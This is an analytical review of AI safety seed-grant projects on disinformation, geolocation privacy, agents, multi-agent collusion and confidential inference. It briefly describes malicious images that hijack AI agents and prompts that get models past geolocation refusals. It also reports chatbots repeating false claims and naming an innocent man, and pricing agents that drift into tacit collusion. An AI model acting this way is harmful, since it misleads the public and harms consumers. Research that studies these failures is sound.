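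AISI could reply that it never promised to pay for finished research. In its call for applications, it described the awards as seed grants and planned "more substantial awards" in later rounds. It gave the first phase three goals: an initial understanding of the risks in key sectors, a wider research community, and promising remedies that later phases could promote. None of these requires a journal article. A team can interview judges or build a prototype within a year, and if the idea proves poor, AISI has lost less money. Short grants also let it support 20 groups with a budget that would have paid for only ten over two years at the same annual rate.

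This is a good argument for small grants but a weaker one for the 12-month limit. UKRI's call on explaining AI systems is also for speculative, high-risk research, but it lets projects run for up to 24 months. A project that runs for the full two years and receives the full sum would get £241,000 a year from UKRI, not much more than AISI's probable £200,000, so the schemes differ mainly in how long they fund projects.

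A year suits projects that describe a risk much better than projects that must build a remedy and then test it, because testing comes last and any delay in hiring leaves less time for it. AISI could have eased the problem at little cost by letting teams spend the same £200,000 over 18 months, or by starting the grant period when the researcher arrived. AISI may have wanted results before the technology moved on, which is a fair concern in this field, but testing a remedy properly is usually worth a six-month delay.

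### Hard choices, courts and four other projects

Ruth Chang of Oxford argues that two options can compare in a fourth way besides better, worse and equal, which she calls parity. Most AI systems allow for only the first three. Suppose a department has to choose between a brilliant researcher and a gifted teacher and cannot rank them. If the two were equal, a slightly better reference for one should settle the choice. Often it wouldn't, which suggests that they were not equal.

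Chang and Hawes are using simplified "toy" models to develop software that recognises such cases and refers them to a person. In the University of Oxford's recruitment example, the software would flag the hard choice, the hiring committee would decide which values mattered most, and the committee's answer would help shape the algorithm's later decisions. The team was also building a prototype app that uses language models to guide people through difficult personal choices. The university's account includes no test results.

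*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) quotes Chang's view that in a hard choice "a machine should halt its processing and await human input", and raises two doubts about it. The first is that people have long let ordinary computer programs make decisions for them, although such programs cannot recognise hard choices either. The second is that keeping a human involved often defeats the purpose of automating a decision.

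The second objection matters more when hard choices are common or must be made quickly. An employer that uses software to sort 1,000 applications loses little if the software refers 20 of them to a committee, but gains almost nothing from it if it refers 600. A self-driving car cannot stop in the middle of a junction and wait for a person to decide which values should apply.

The first objection is weaker when many organisations use the same system. One manager who picks arbitrarily between two candidates on a par does little harm, because the loser can apply elsewhere. If 500 employers use software that breaks the tie in the same way, the same person may lose every time. This is perhaps the best reason to call the project systemic safety, but it is also a reason to add some randomness to the software, which would be much easier than developing a new theory of value. Chang would probably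 reject that solution, since she holds that an arbitrary selection between options on a par is never permissible in itself.

Chang makes larger claims for the theory than toy models can support. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she predicts that if developers continue on their present course, AI will "definitely" become misaligned, meaning that its choices will depart from what people want. Her reason is that current systems force a solution on hard choices. She also calls her own work "a very small part" of the answer, which more accurately describes what a one-year grant can contribute.

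At Ulster, John Keers's team set out to write ethical guidelines and policy recommendations for AI in judicial decisions, beginning with the courts of England and Wales. Keers said that AI was not yet used for such decisions, so the team was preparing safeguards. The team discussed the subject with senior judges in London in early July 2025, according to Ulster University's *Exploring Agentic AI in Judicial Decision Making* (2025). Keers and McCord presented early insights in Vienna later that month, according to the university's *CLT Team Presents AI and Judicial Decision-Making Research in Vienna* (2025).

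The Ulster centre has since won a separate award, which Ulster University says will pay for a workshop, exchanges with European researchers and early guidance for judges, regulators and technology suppliers. This gives some support to the argument for seed grants, although the centre might have won the second award without the first.

AISI's announcement gives little more than titles for the other four projects, so these descriptions are partly inference. Alexander Serb and Themis Prodromakis at Edinburgh called theirs *Artificial intelligence Enabled Guide for Investment Strategies*, or AEGIS. It sounds like an AI tool for advising investors. AISI had asked for better ways to check financial AI and simulate its failures, and if many investors followed the same AI adviser, it could add to the danger of everyone buying or selling at once. The project would fit the programme well if it studied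 that danger, but not if it only tried to improve returns.

The East Anglia and Sussex project is called *Building Resilience and Accountability in Artificial Intelligence Navigation*, which the team shortens to BRA(AI)N. Accountability usually means that an identifiable person or organisation must explain a decision and answer for its consequences. This becomes difficult when one organisation trains a model, another adapts it and a third uses it, since each can blame the others. The title does not specify whose use of AI the team would study.

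Newton's Tree's project, *Clinical LLM Integration and Oversight* (CLIO), concerns the use of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in clinical care. A hospital that introduces one needs to know who checks its output and how staff would notice if an update made it worse. The company's lead, Haris Shuaib, has a practical advantage over a university team because his company's business is putting AI into hospitals. The company also has a commercial interest in hospitals deciding they need oversight tools, so its findings would be more convincing if another group reproduced them.

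Qian Lu, Vasile Palade and Huw Davis at Coventry are studying the use of synthetic data in developing self-driving vehicles. Synthetic data consists of artificial examples, such as AI-generated images of a street, which developers can use to train or test driving software when real recordings are scarce. It lets them include dangerous events, such as a child running into the road, without waiting for these to happen. But if a generator leaves out some danger, such as a cyclist in heavy rain, the software may never learn to deal with it, and tests that use the same generator would not reveal the mistake. If several manufacturers relied on that generator, their vehicles could all fail in the same weather. AISI had asked researchers in its guide to examine a similar risk, the failure of many transport systems at once.

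## Projects on disinformation and privacy

Two of the 20 projects study false or unreliable information, and two study privacy. Three of the four teams have published work linked to their grants. No results have been found from the fourth team, which is studying smart wearable devices.

### Rumours after an attack

In July 2024 an attacker murdered three girls in Southport, a town in north-west England. False claims that he was a Muslim immigrant soon spread online, and during several days of riots that followed, rioters attacked migrants and injured police officers. The police had released little information about the attacker, and some people who wanted to know who he was believed whoever offered an answer. AI makes it easier to invent such false claims and to make them convincing.

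The Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) used its grant to study this problem. Stockwell (2025), in *Meta Oversight Board*, a submission to the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, described the study as part of AISI's grants programme and promised a report in early 2026. CETaS published the report that February as *Adding Fuel to the Fire*. According to Horton (2026), in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*, the team reviewed earlier research, interviewed 25 experts from government, industry and universities, and simulated a security incident. It found at least 15 major crises since July 2024 in which people had used AI to create or spread falsehoods, or chatbots had repeated them.

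*Riot Starter* (Stockwell, 2026) follows false content through three stages: someone generates it, websites and automated accounts spread it, and chatbots repeat it to people who ask what is going on. After the terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in Australia in December 2025, a pro-Kremlin network shared a fake image that appeared to show a survivor staging his injuries. The image received more than 10 million views. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, told users that a fake image of the shooting was genuine, according to The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news*.

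Some of the damage is done without malice. After the shooting of the American activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, people put the FBI's blurry pictures of the suspect through AI tools that sharpen images. These tools fill in missing detail by guessing, and many of the results were wrong, even changing the suspect's face and shirt. Anyone who resembled an invented face might have been in danger. The chatbot Grok also named an innocent man as the killer.

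It is harder to say how much AI contributed to the violence. The team looked for crises in which AI had played a part, so its count of 15 can't show whether crises with AI turn out worse than crises without it. In Southport, an ordinary anti-immigrant account was also spreading the claim about a Muslim suspect. In Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*, Stockwell says there is no evidence that AI has directly influenced an election result, and that AI tools produced only about 4 to 5 per cent of the disinformation in the European elections.

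Stockwell's submission, however, cites an analysis of the Southport riots in which people were three times more likely to view violent, xenophobic material if AI had generated it. If AI produced 5 per cent of the false posts during a riot, and each drew three times as many views as the others, AI would account for about 14 per cent of the views, which is enough to worry about, though most of the problem would remain without AI.

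CETaS asked the government for a crisis plan specifically for AI, with indicators to monitor, severity thresholds at which officials would step in, and agreed ways of exchanging data with AI companies. It asked developers to have their chatbots warn users that answers about an unfolding event may be wrong. It also wanted Ofcom, the communications regulator, to examine the money people make from AI-generated falsehoods.

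The request to Ofcom has the best evidence behind it. Channel3Now, the website that first published a false name for the Southport suspect, was produced by a service that promoted AI-written content as a source of passive income. In May 2025 a driver hit crowds at Liverpool football club's victory parade. Stockwell reports that 40 per cent of the posts speculating that he was an immigrant or asylum seeker came from fake accounts, apparently run to earn money from the attention. Stopping the advertising income would remove much of the reason to run such sites and accounts, and a regulator would not have to prove that AI had written anything. This would do little against state propaganda, which doesn't need to make money.

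The thresholds would be hard to set. Officials would act too late if they waited until an image had 10 million views, but would be chasing rumours every week if they acted after a few thousand. How fast views grow would probably be a better guide than the total, but officials can see this only if platforms share their data, so an agreement to share it matters more than the exact threshold. The chatbot warning is easy to add, but people quickly get used to dismissing warnings. Preventing chatbots from naming any suspect before the police do would give stronger protection.

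CETaS's most useful suggestion for the police, releasing a suspect's description promptly, has little to do with AI. Merseyside Police quickly described the Liverpool suspect as a 53-year-old white British man, and CETaS believes this helped prevent unrest, according to News Sniffer's *Community leaders can help curb false claims online after attacks in UK*. This is plausible, but it rests on a comparison with Southport, where the crime was far worse. The description also contradicted the rumour. If the suspect had been an immigrant, a prompt and accurate statement might not have calmed anyone.

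AI may also help correct false beliefs. Stockwell cites an experiment in which 2,000 believers in conspiracy theories talked to DebunkBot, a chatbot that argues against such theories, and their confidence in them fell by 20 per cent. Some of the effect lasted up to two months. But DebunkBot relied on a large body of knowledge about established theories, and in the first hours after an attack nobody has collected the facts that such a chatbot would need.

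### Scoring the credibility of websites

Readers often have no quick way to check whether an unfamiliar news site is reliable. Experts have rated only a tiny fraction of the tens of millions of sites. The Oxford, McGill and Mila team is trying to use AI to estimate the ratings experts would give the rest.

Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CrediBench*, present a large set of web data and several models trained on it. They acknowledge the AISI grant, among other funding. Their approach is to score a whole web domain, such as a newspaper's site, instead of checking each claim on it. The best version works as follows:

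1. The team takes a month of data from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and turns it into a network of domains connected by hyperlinks. It drops domains with fewer than three links. For December 2024 this left 45 million domains and about a billion links.
2. A language model converts the text on each domain's pages into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists.
3. A graph neural network, a type of AI designed for networks, produces another list of numbers for each domain from the sites around it. During training it learns which of a domain's neighbours matter most.
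4. The system averages each list over three months, joins the two together and passes them to a small neural network, which gives the domain a score between 0 and 1.

The small network learns to do this from domains that people have already rated. The team used scores for 11,520 news domains, with each score combining the judgements of six expert sources. It trained the models on 60 per cent of the domains, used 20 per cent to adjust the settings and kept the rest, about 2,300 at most, for the test. The table shows how far the predictions were, on average, from the experts' scores, using the December data.

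| What the prediction used | Average error |
|---|---|
| The same average score for every site | 0.167 |
| The site's address, judged by a language model | 0.162 |
| The address and a web search | 0.158 |
| Features of the links, with an older method | 0.145 |
| Links, with a graph neural network | 0.128 |
| Text | 0.118 |
| Text and links | 0.111 |
| Text and links over three months | 0.107 |

An error of 0.107 means that a site with an expert score of 0.60 might typically get 0.49 or 0.71. The summary of *CrediBench* compares this error with the language model's 0.162, which is a reduction of 34 per cent. The error is 26 per cent lower than the older method's 0.145, but even this may overstate the improvement somewhat, because the team could reproduce only some of the features that the older method normally uses. Text alone provides most of the improvement, and links and time add a little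 more.

The average also doesn't show some large mistakes. The best model's largest error was 0.515, about half the scale. A platform that automatically demoted low-scoring sites could therefore make a respectable local newspaper hard to find. It would be safer to use the scores to decide which sites a person should check first.

The team also trained models for a simpler task, sorting domains into credible and not credible, and got 85 per cent right, compared with 56 per cent for the best older method. This mostly measures success at detecting phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. Of the 662,575 labelled domains, about 650,000 come from collections of phishing sites and of legitimate sites for comparison, and fewer than 5,000 come from lists about misinformation. When the team trained a model on the misinformation lists alone and tested it on all the domains, it got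 47 per cent right, and its scores match those of a program that gives every site the same answer. Detecting misinformation is evidently a different problem from detecting phishing.

The system would also struggle in the kind of crisis that CETaS studied. Riots develop within days, but the archive comes out monthly. A site set up last week may have too few links to be in the network. Links also change quickly. The accuracy of a model that used only links fell from 73 per cent in October to below 48 per cent on November's data, although adding text almost removed the drop. People who run dishonest sites could also exchange links to raise their scores, as they have long done to climb search rankings.

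The scores are more likely to be useful as part of a larger tool. Kondrup and colleagues recommend that other researchers combine text, links and changes over time, and they have released the data, the code and a package for looking up scores. A company could stop its chatbot from relying on low-scoring sites when it searches the web, which would address one cause of the errors that Stockwell describes. Fact-checking tools that examine single claims could use the scores in the same way. *Veracity* (2025) describes an open-source tool of this type, which uses language models to search the web for evidence and explain a verdict. The paper lists better measures of credibility as future work.

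The grant's title refers to AI agents that check information. *CrediBench* provides a component for such agents, but its experiments do not test whether readers who see the scores believe fewer false stories.

### Working out where someone took a photograph

People can unintentionally reveal where they live by posting photographs that show a shop sign, a type of tree or the shape of a roof. A stalker no longer needs to know much geography to use such clues, because he can ask a vision-language model, an AI model that accepts both images and text. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions a man who used a Japanese pop idol's selfies to work out where she lived and then assaulted her.

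The Southampton, University College London and Queensland team tested how well 25 models could work out where a photo was taken. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) reports the results and acknowledges the grant. The team removed the location data that cameras often store in image files, so the models had only the picture. It then asked each model for the country, city, neighbourhood and exact place, with reasons and a latitude and longitude.

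To score an answer, the team calculated the distance over the earth's surface between the model's coordinates and the true ones, using the haversine formula:

d = 2r · arcsin √[ sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ · cos φ₂ · sin²(Δλ/2) ]

Here r is the earth's radius (6,371 km), φ₁ and φ₂ are the two latitudes, and Δφ and Δλ are the differences in latitude and longitude. The cosines account for lines of longitude getting closer together towards the poles. In London, a guess that is 0.01 degrees too far north is off by 1.1 km, while one that is 0.01 degrees too far east is off by only 0.7 km. The main measure, Recall@1km, is the percentage of photographs that a model places within 1 km of the right location, so only the eastern guess would count.

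GPT-4.1 from OpenAI did best on this measure, but its results varied enormously with the type of photograph.

| Type of photograph | Number in the set | Placed correctly by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to social media posts | 1,000 | 61% within 1 km |
| Mixed outdoor scenes from Flickr, small set | 237 | 23.2% within 1 km |
| Mixed outdoor scenes from Flickr, large set | 3,000 | 19.1% within 1 km |
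| Street views from around the world | 500 | 11.6% within 100 km |

Grainge and colleagues conclude that models are better at recognising places where people gather than at recognising landscapes or ordinary streets. They see this as bad because it helps a stalker more than a disaster relief team. Text in the images may explain at least part of the difference. About 85 per cent of the photographs in the social media set contain text, and a model that can read the name of a restaurant may need no other clue. The team could test this by blurring the text and running the models again. If the score collapsed, users could easily reduce the risk by checking their pictures for signs before posting them.

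The ranking of the best models means little, because GPT-4.1 scored 61 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo each scored 60. All 25 scores on the social media set are also whole percentages, which is very unlikely with 1,000 photographs unless the team rounded them. If it instead used only 100 photographs, chance alone could move a score by about ten points. The gap between GPT-4.1 and the best freely downloadable model, Qwen 2.5, which scored 36 per cent, is still much too large to be explained by chance.

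Other evidence roughly supports the low figure for street views. Jay, Nguyen and colleagues tested models on Google Street View images in *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (2025) and found that many had a median error below 300 km. At least half of these models' guesses were therefore within 300 km, which is often close enough to identify the country but not to find a house.

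Some models failed more often because they refused to answer than because they could not recognise the place. OpenAI's o4-mini gave no usable location in 61 per cent of cases, mainly because it refused. However, Wang and colleagues found that carefully worded prompts raised the response rate of the models they tested to 100 per cent. A regulator should not accept refusals as sufficient protection unless the developer has tested them against someone trying to get round them.

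Grainge and colleagues call for ethical safeguards, openness about how models behave and better protection for users, without specifying any of these in detail. Their grant's title includes "mitigating" the risk as well as assessing it, but the paper deals with the assessment. This work is also close to the model testing that AISI already does. However, the method is easy to repeat, so a data protection regulator could run it on each new model and ask the developer to explain a sharp rise.

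Wang's team, which is based in China and is not part of the AISI project, offers a more specific defence. Their method uses an image generator to alter photographs before people post them, making changes that viewers barely notice but that cause models to misidentify the location. On commercial models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, this cut the share of photographs located to within 1 km of the correct place to below 5 per cent. A social media company could apply the method automatically to every upload. It would not protect the billions of pictures already online, and it might not work against later models.

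However, making models worse at this task could make news footage harder to check. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025, Grok described old footage of an airport in Sudan as an Indian missile strike on a Pakistani airbase. A journalist with a good location tool might have spotted the mistake in minutes. GPT-4.1 named the right country about three-quarters of the time on average across the four sets, so its answer would have been a useful hint but not proof. Journalists usually need only the country or city to check footage, whereas a stalker needs the street. Developers could therefore keep the benefit and remove much of the danger by limiting their models to approximate locations, although a determined user might get round that limit too.

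### Smart glasses and bystanders

Smart glasses can record people who have not agreed to it and may not realise that the glasses contain a camera. AI could also let the wearer identify them. *Wearable AR in Everyday Contexts* (2025) mentions Harvard students who modified a pair to recognise faces and show personal information about people in public. Mark McGill, Richard Jones and Tanaya Guha lead WearAI, the Glasgow and Edinburgh project on such devices. The AI Security Institute expected the privacy projects to develop sociotechnical solutions, which for glasses would mean addressing the wearer's habits and the bystander's rights as well as the camera.

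According to *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of the field, other researchers have already tested a system that hides bystanders but leaves visible the people the wearer is interacting with. In a trial with 16 people, it protected 98.14 per cent of bystanders and kept 96.27 per cent of the intended subjects visible. It had trouble when people moved quickly between mask updates.

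Those figures are encouraging, but the trial was small, with only 16 people. At the same rate, a camera user who walked past 500 people in a day would still record about nine of them without protection. The errors may also mostly affect people who move fast, such as children and cyclists.

Methods for obtaining consent are less developed than masking. The survey describes a study in which 17 focus group participants and 11 privacy experts suggested how users of such devices could make privacy choices during brief or repeated interactions, but nobody compared the suggestions in everyday use. Getting consent from bystanders is harder still, because asking every passer-by on a busy street is impractical, so a default setting will decide most cases. Protection also depends on the wearer leaving it switched on, and the wearer has the least reason to do so. To protect bystanders, a regulator would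 therefore probably have to place the duty on manufacturers.

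## Projects on AI agents and the systems they run on

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with little supervision. It repeatedly reads its surroundings, such as an inbox or a web page, chooses an action, carries it out through a connected tool, and uses the result to choose the next action. An agent can act on its own mistakes, for example by sending an email or paying a bill, whereas a mistake in a chatbot's answer usually does no harm until a person acts on it.

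Game theorists use the word "agent" more broadly, for anything that chooses actions according to a strategy, even a few lines of code. Projects at Oxford and Leeds study agents in the narrower sense, while one at King's College London mainly studies agents in the broader sense. A project at Edinburgh is about agents in games, and one at Imperial College London is about the computers that run the models.

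### Agents that operate a computer

Adel Bibi, Philip Torr and Adam Mahdi at Oxford study agents that use a computer's operating system much as an employee would. Bibi told the University of Oxford that many companies already used agents at scale, for tasks such as bank transactions, travel bookings and customer support. His team wants to identify the risks, develop new tests and work towards certifying agents as safe.

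Weaknesses in AI agents become a systemic risk when many organisations depend on the same few agents, because every copy of an agent probably has the same weaknesses.

*MIP against Agent* (2025) describes malicious images that can take control of an AI agent. The paper credits Bibi's award under the award's early name, "Fast Grant". It came out in March 2025, about a month after AISI had asked winners to be ready to start, so the team had probably done most of the research before the money arrived.

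### What a certificate would promise

Certifying an agent means proving a claim about its behaviour under stated conditions, or supporting that claim with statistics. For example, the claim might be that, with certain programs and permissions, the agent will pay an unapproved account in fewer than one task in 1,000. A certificate puts a limit on failures that nobody has found yet, whereas ordinary testing finds particular failures.

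If an agent fails a proportion p of tasks, its chance of completing n independent tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that p is below 0.001, a tester needs 0.999ⁿ to be no more than 0.05, which takes 2,995 tasks in a row without a failure. Allowing for one failure raises the number to about 4,700. The tester has to repeat the tests when the developer updates the model.

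This certificate holds only if the test tasks resemble the real ones, and an attacker will look for a task that doesn't resemble them. Protection against attackers requires a guarantee for every input in a defined set. For some programs that label images, researchers can prove that no alteration below a certain size will change the label. Such a set is much harder to define for an agent, because a web page can contain almost anything. Small risks also add up over a long task. If each step is 99.9 per cent safe and the steps are independent, at least one step will go wrong in about 5 per cent of 50-step tasks.

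A more practical certificate might cover the limits that other software places on the agent. If a bank's software refuses any transfer above £100 without a person's approval, an engineer can prove that the agent cannot make a larger transfer alone, however badly it behaves. The engineer doesn't have to understand the model to do this, though the customer loses some convenience.

### Agents that run a phone network

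At Leeds, Syed Zaidi, Zeinab Nezami (whom AISI lists as Nizami) and Maryam Hafeez study agents that interfere with each other even though they share a goal. Nezami, Bano and colleagues call this miscoordination in *Safety and Risk Pathways in Cooperative Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), and it can happen without an attacker or a selfish agent. For example, one agent might reserve radio spectrum based on local measurements while another follows a plan based on different information, and callers lose their connection.

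Many other services depend on phone and internet networks, so this is a systemic problem in the ordinary sense. Internet failures cost British businesses £3.7 billion in 2023, according to a figure cited in the team's second paper. Outside the project, Singh, Bhat and colleagues (2025) found in *Agentic AI for Ultra-Modern Networks* that a simple automated controller improved performance in its own part of a network but destabilised the neighbouring parts.

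The Leeds system has five agents that work in sequence. A planner suggests solutions, a coordinator picks one, an allocator outlines how to divide radio capacity, a coder turns the outline into a program, and an analyser checks the result and sends it back if necessary. The team gave each agent a "persona", a written description of its priorities and style, and measured the effects of changing the personas. Both papers acknowledge a UKRI grant on agent cooperation and telecom safety, which matches the AISI award.

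The first experiment used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. Each agent had two possible personas, which made 32 combinations, and the team tried these on five questions over five runs. The analyser's score (higher is better) averaged about 10 in the first run and 46 to 48 in later runs. By the fifth run, the three best combinations averaged 60 to 63 and the worst were at about 30. The best combinations included a "creative" planner.

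The second is larger. Nezami, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Safety Assessment of Persona-Driven Multi-Agent Systems in O-RAN*, used GPT-4o mini and gave each of five agents three possible personas. They tested all 243 combinations on two tasks: saving energy while maintaining service, and moving users between parts of the network to balance the load. This time the creative planner had the worst effect of any persona, lowering the planner's average score by 14.3 points compared with the default. A coordinator that concentrated on long-term strategy had the best effect, a gain of 13.9 points.

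The first paper's results gave network operators a reason to adopt the creative planner, but the second's did not. The two experiments used different models and measures, so their results do not strictly contradict each other, but they suggest that advice about personas does not carry over well from one set-up to another.

An allocator told to maximise efficiency raised its own score by 11.3 points but lowered the other agents' scores by 1.25 points on average. Anyone who tested the allocator alone would have recommended the change. The side effect is small, though, and the team gives no margin of error for it, so the result illustrates how improving one agent could harm others but is not a reliable estimate of how much.

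The team also scored the quality of the code, out of 100, as the agents revised it.

| Part of the score | First run | Third run |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 74.1 | 81.0 |
| Behaviour when the code runs | 58.9 | 58.8 |
| Compliance with policy | 100 | 100 |
| Formal guarantees | 56.9 | 94.0 |
| **Average** | **72.5** | **83.4** |

Most of the rise came from formal guarantees, which in this system are fairly light checks, such as whether the code handles errors. The score for how the code runs, which probably matters most to a caller, did not improve.

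The persona scores have two problems. GPT-4o mini both produced the work and marked it, and a model may score work like its own too highly. Each persona also had its own marking criteria. On the second task the efficiency persona scored 0.77 and the fairness persona 0.50, which may only mean that fairness is harder to achieve. The method of changing one agent and measuring all five will probably stay useful for longer than the numbers, especially since both models were old when the papers appeared. The method could also reach the industry through the second paper's co-authors, who include staff from Ericsson, Amazon's cloud business and the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, where Nezami now works.

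### How two pricing agents can collude by accident

The Leeds agents share a goal, but agents working for different owners often don't. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides interactions between agents into cooperative, competitive and mixed-motive, where the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone, Vaishak Belle and Shay Cohen lead the Edinburgh project, which aims to understand and improve how agents behave in competitive and cooperative games. The AI Security Institute says this group of projects aims to find out how competition or collusion might emerge "without designer intent". No results from the Edinburgh project have been found, but a small game with invented numbers shows how agents can come to compete or collude without being designed to.

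Two shops, A and B, sell the same product, and each lets an agent set its price every week. The table shows their weekly profits.

| | B charges a high price | B charges a low price |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges a high price** | A £10,000, B £10,000 | A £3,000, B £14,000 |
| **A charges a low price** | A £14,000, B £3,000 | A £5,000, B £5,000 |

In any single week, a shop earns more by charging the low price, whatever the other shop does. A earns £14,000 instead of £10,000 if B's price is high, and £5,000 instead of £3,000 if B's price is low. If both shops thought only about the current week, they would both charge the low price, and their customers would benefit.

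Now suppose each agent follows a simple rule: it keeps last week's price if it earned at least £8,000, and otherwise changes it. If both start low, each earns £5,000, so both switch to the high price. In the second week each earns £10,000, and neither changes its price again. If one shop starts high and the other low, the high-priced shop cuts its price first, each earns £5,000, and then both raise their prices, so they reach the high price one week later than if both had started low.

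B also earns less if it undercuts the high price. If it undercuts A for a week, it earns £14,000, but A then cuts its price and both earn £5,000 the next week before they return to the high price. B makes £19,000 in those two weeks instead of £20,000. If B keeps undercutting, its profit alternates between £14,000 and £5,000, an average of £9,500 a week, compared with £10,000 at the high price.

The customers now pay the high price indefinitely, although neither owner asked for this and the agents never exchanged a message. A competition authority would find no agreement to prosecute. Someone who inspected either agent's rule would see no mention of the other shop, and the problem appears only when the two rules run together. It also depends on the target, which an owner might hardly think about. If the target were £4,000 instead of £8,000, both shops would meet it with £5,000 and the price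 would stay low.

Real agents are more complicated, but some evidence suggests that language models behave similarly. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that agents tended to cooperate in a Cournot game, in which rival firms decide how much to produce. Such firms normally cooperate by producing less so that the price rises. According to the paper, its results depend on the instructions and the models used.

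This complicates any attempt to "improve" agents, the aim stated in Edinburgh's title. Training them to cooperate more would help in a phone network but harm the customers of these two shops, so the designer has to decide who should benefit before deciding how agents should behave.

### Hundreds of assistants and one shared resource

At King's, Yali Du's team studies the opposite problem, in which agents cooperate too little. Suppose thousands of AI assistants use the same online service. Each serves its owner best by sending as many requests as it can, but if they all do this, the service slows down for everyone. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a real case in which AI programs collecting training data overwhelmed some small websites that host computer code.

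The team used three games. In the simplest, each player has a token worth 1, which they can keep or put into a pot. The pot is doubled and split equally among all players, including those who kept their token. Everyone ends up with 2 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. But in a group of four, a contributor gets back only 0.5 from their own token, so a player always does better by keeping it. In a group of 64, a contributor gets back about 0.03.

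In the second game, a disaster happens unless at least half the players pay to prevent it. In the third, players harvest a resource, such as a forest, that recovers only if enough of them hold back.

The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each described a strategy in words, with either a selfish or a collective attitude, and then turned it into code. The team collected 9,216 strategies and ran them in games of 20 rounds. Because the model writes the strategy once instead of choosing every move, the team could test groups of up to 256, and a developer can read a strategy before using it.

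No model was the most cooperative in every setting. Gemini's strategies did well in the token game even when every player was selfish, while GPT's came close to the worst possible result when most were selfish. But in the harvesting game, groups of 64 made up entirely of Gemini's collective strategies reached only half of the possible welfare, a problem that tests with groups of four would not have revealed.

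The team then simulated 512 users who could copy each other's choice of model and attitude, and were more likely to copy those who earned more. After 2,000 rounds of copying, the results depended heavily on group size. Welfare is measured from 0 (the worst possible outcome) to 100 (the best).

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
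|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token game | 40% | 65 | 11% | 4 |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 57 | 9% | 23 |
| Harvesting | 56% | 91 | 19% | 15 |

A welfare score of 4 in the token game means that players received about 1.04 each per round when they could have had 2.

The collapse in the token game follows largely from its rules. Keeping the token always earns a player more, so if users copy whoever earns most, selfishness will tend to spread whether the players are language models or people. The differences between models are better evidence about AI, but they come from small, cheap models that the team told to reason only briefly to save money. The players were also anonymous and could not communicate, whereas real companies that share a service can sign contracts, and the service can limit how much each of them uses. Willis and colleagues recommend such measures and present their results as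 a sign of risk rather than a forecast.

The paper credits an EPSRC grant whose number is two below that of the Leeds award, so it is probably the AISI grant. The research had begun before that grant. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (January 2025), from the King's group, names other funders. According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), that earlier work found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned towards cooperation in a two-player game. The grant seems to have funded the extension from two players to hundreds, which produced much less encouraging results.

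### Keeping a prompt and a model private from each other

Marios Kogias and Hamed Haddadi at Imperial want to run AI models so that a model's owner and its user don't have to trust each other. For example, a hospital may want a language model to summarise patients' records without letting the model's owner or a cloud company see them. The owner doesn't want the hospital or the cloud company to copy the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model valuable. The problem is systemic because a few cloud companies store data for a large part of the economy, and one breach could affect many of their customers.

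The usual solution is a trusted execution environment, or enclave. This is a protected area of a computer that the rest of the machine cannot read, including the software that controls it. It works roughly like this:

1. The processor sets aside protected memory and loads the program that will run the model.
2. The hardware issues a signed report that identifies this program. The process is called attestation.
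3. The model's owner checks the report and sends the weights in encrypted form, with a key that only the enclave receives.
4. The hospital checks the same report and sends its records, also encrypted.
5. The enclave decrypts both, runs the model and returns an encrypted answer to the hospital.

The cloud company handles only encrypted data, the model's owner never sees the hospital's records, and the hospital never sees the model's weights. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes using enclaves in this way when AI helps to assess applications for public money. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that enclaves slow a version of Meta's Llama model with 8 billion weights by less than 7 per cent, and one with 70 billion hardly at all.

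The enclave protects whatever the program in the second step does, even if the program leaks the records by secretly saving them to a file that the model's owner can open. Somebody therefore has to inspect the program, and all the parties have to trust the maker of the chip.

Kogias and Haddadi's project, *C3Infer*, covers compartmentalised, confidential and certified inference (running a model after its training). *CAEC* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2025) deals with compartmentalisation. Both project leads co-wrote the paper, and its subject fits the grant closely, but that alone does not prove that AISI funded the work.

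Engineers often split a service between several enclaves so that a fault in one does not expose the rest. Existing designs keep each enclave's memory separate, so to exchange data, two enclaves must encrypt it, pass it through ordinary memory and decrypt it again. If both need the same model, each must hold its own copy. The Imperial team changed the firmware of a design by the chip company Arm so that enclaves that have checked each other's reports can share protected memory.

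Messages between enclaves then needed up to 209 times fewer processor cycles than with encryption. This matters little for a chatbot, because questions and answers are short and a processor can encrypt them almost instantly. The saving in memory is likely to be more useful. Three enclaves that shared one small Llama model needed 4.3 gigabytes instead of 7.8, a reduction of 44 per cent. In a separate test, the older GPT-2 model took 13.4 seconds on average to answer, whether the enclaves shared it or not.

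No chip with the necessary features was on sale at the time, so the team measured speed on a cheap circuit board that imitated those features in software. A real chip may run at a different speed. The team also excluded attacks by people with physical access to the machine and attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing.

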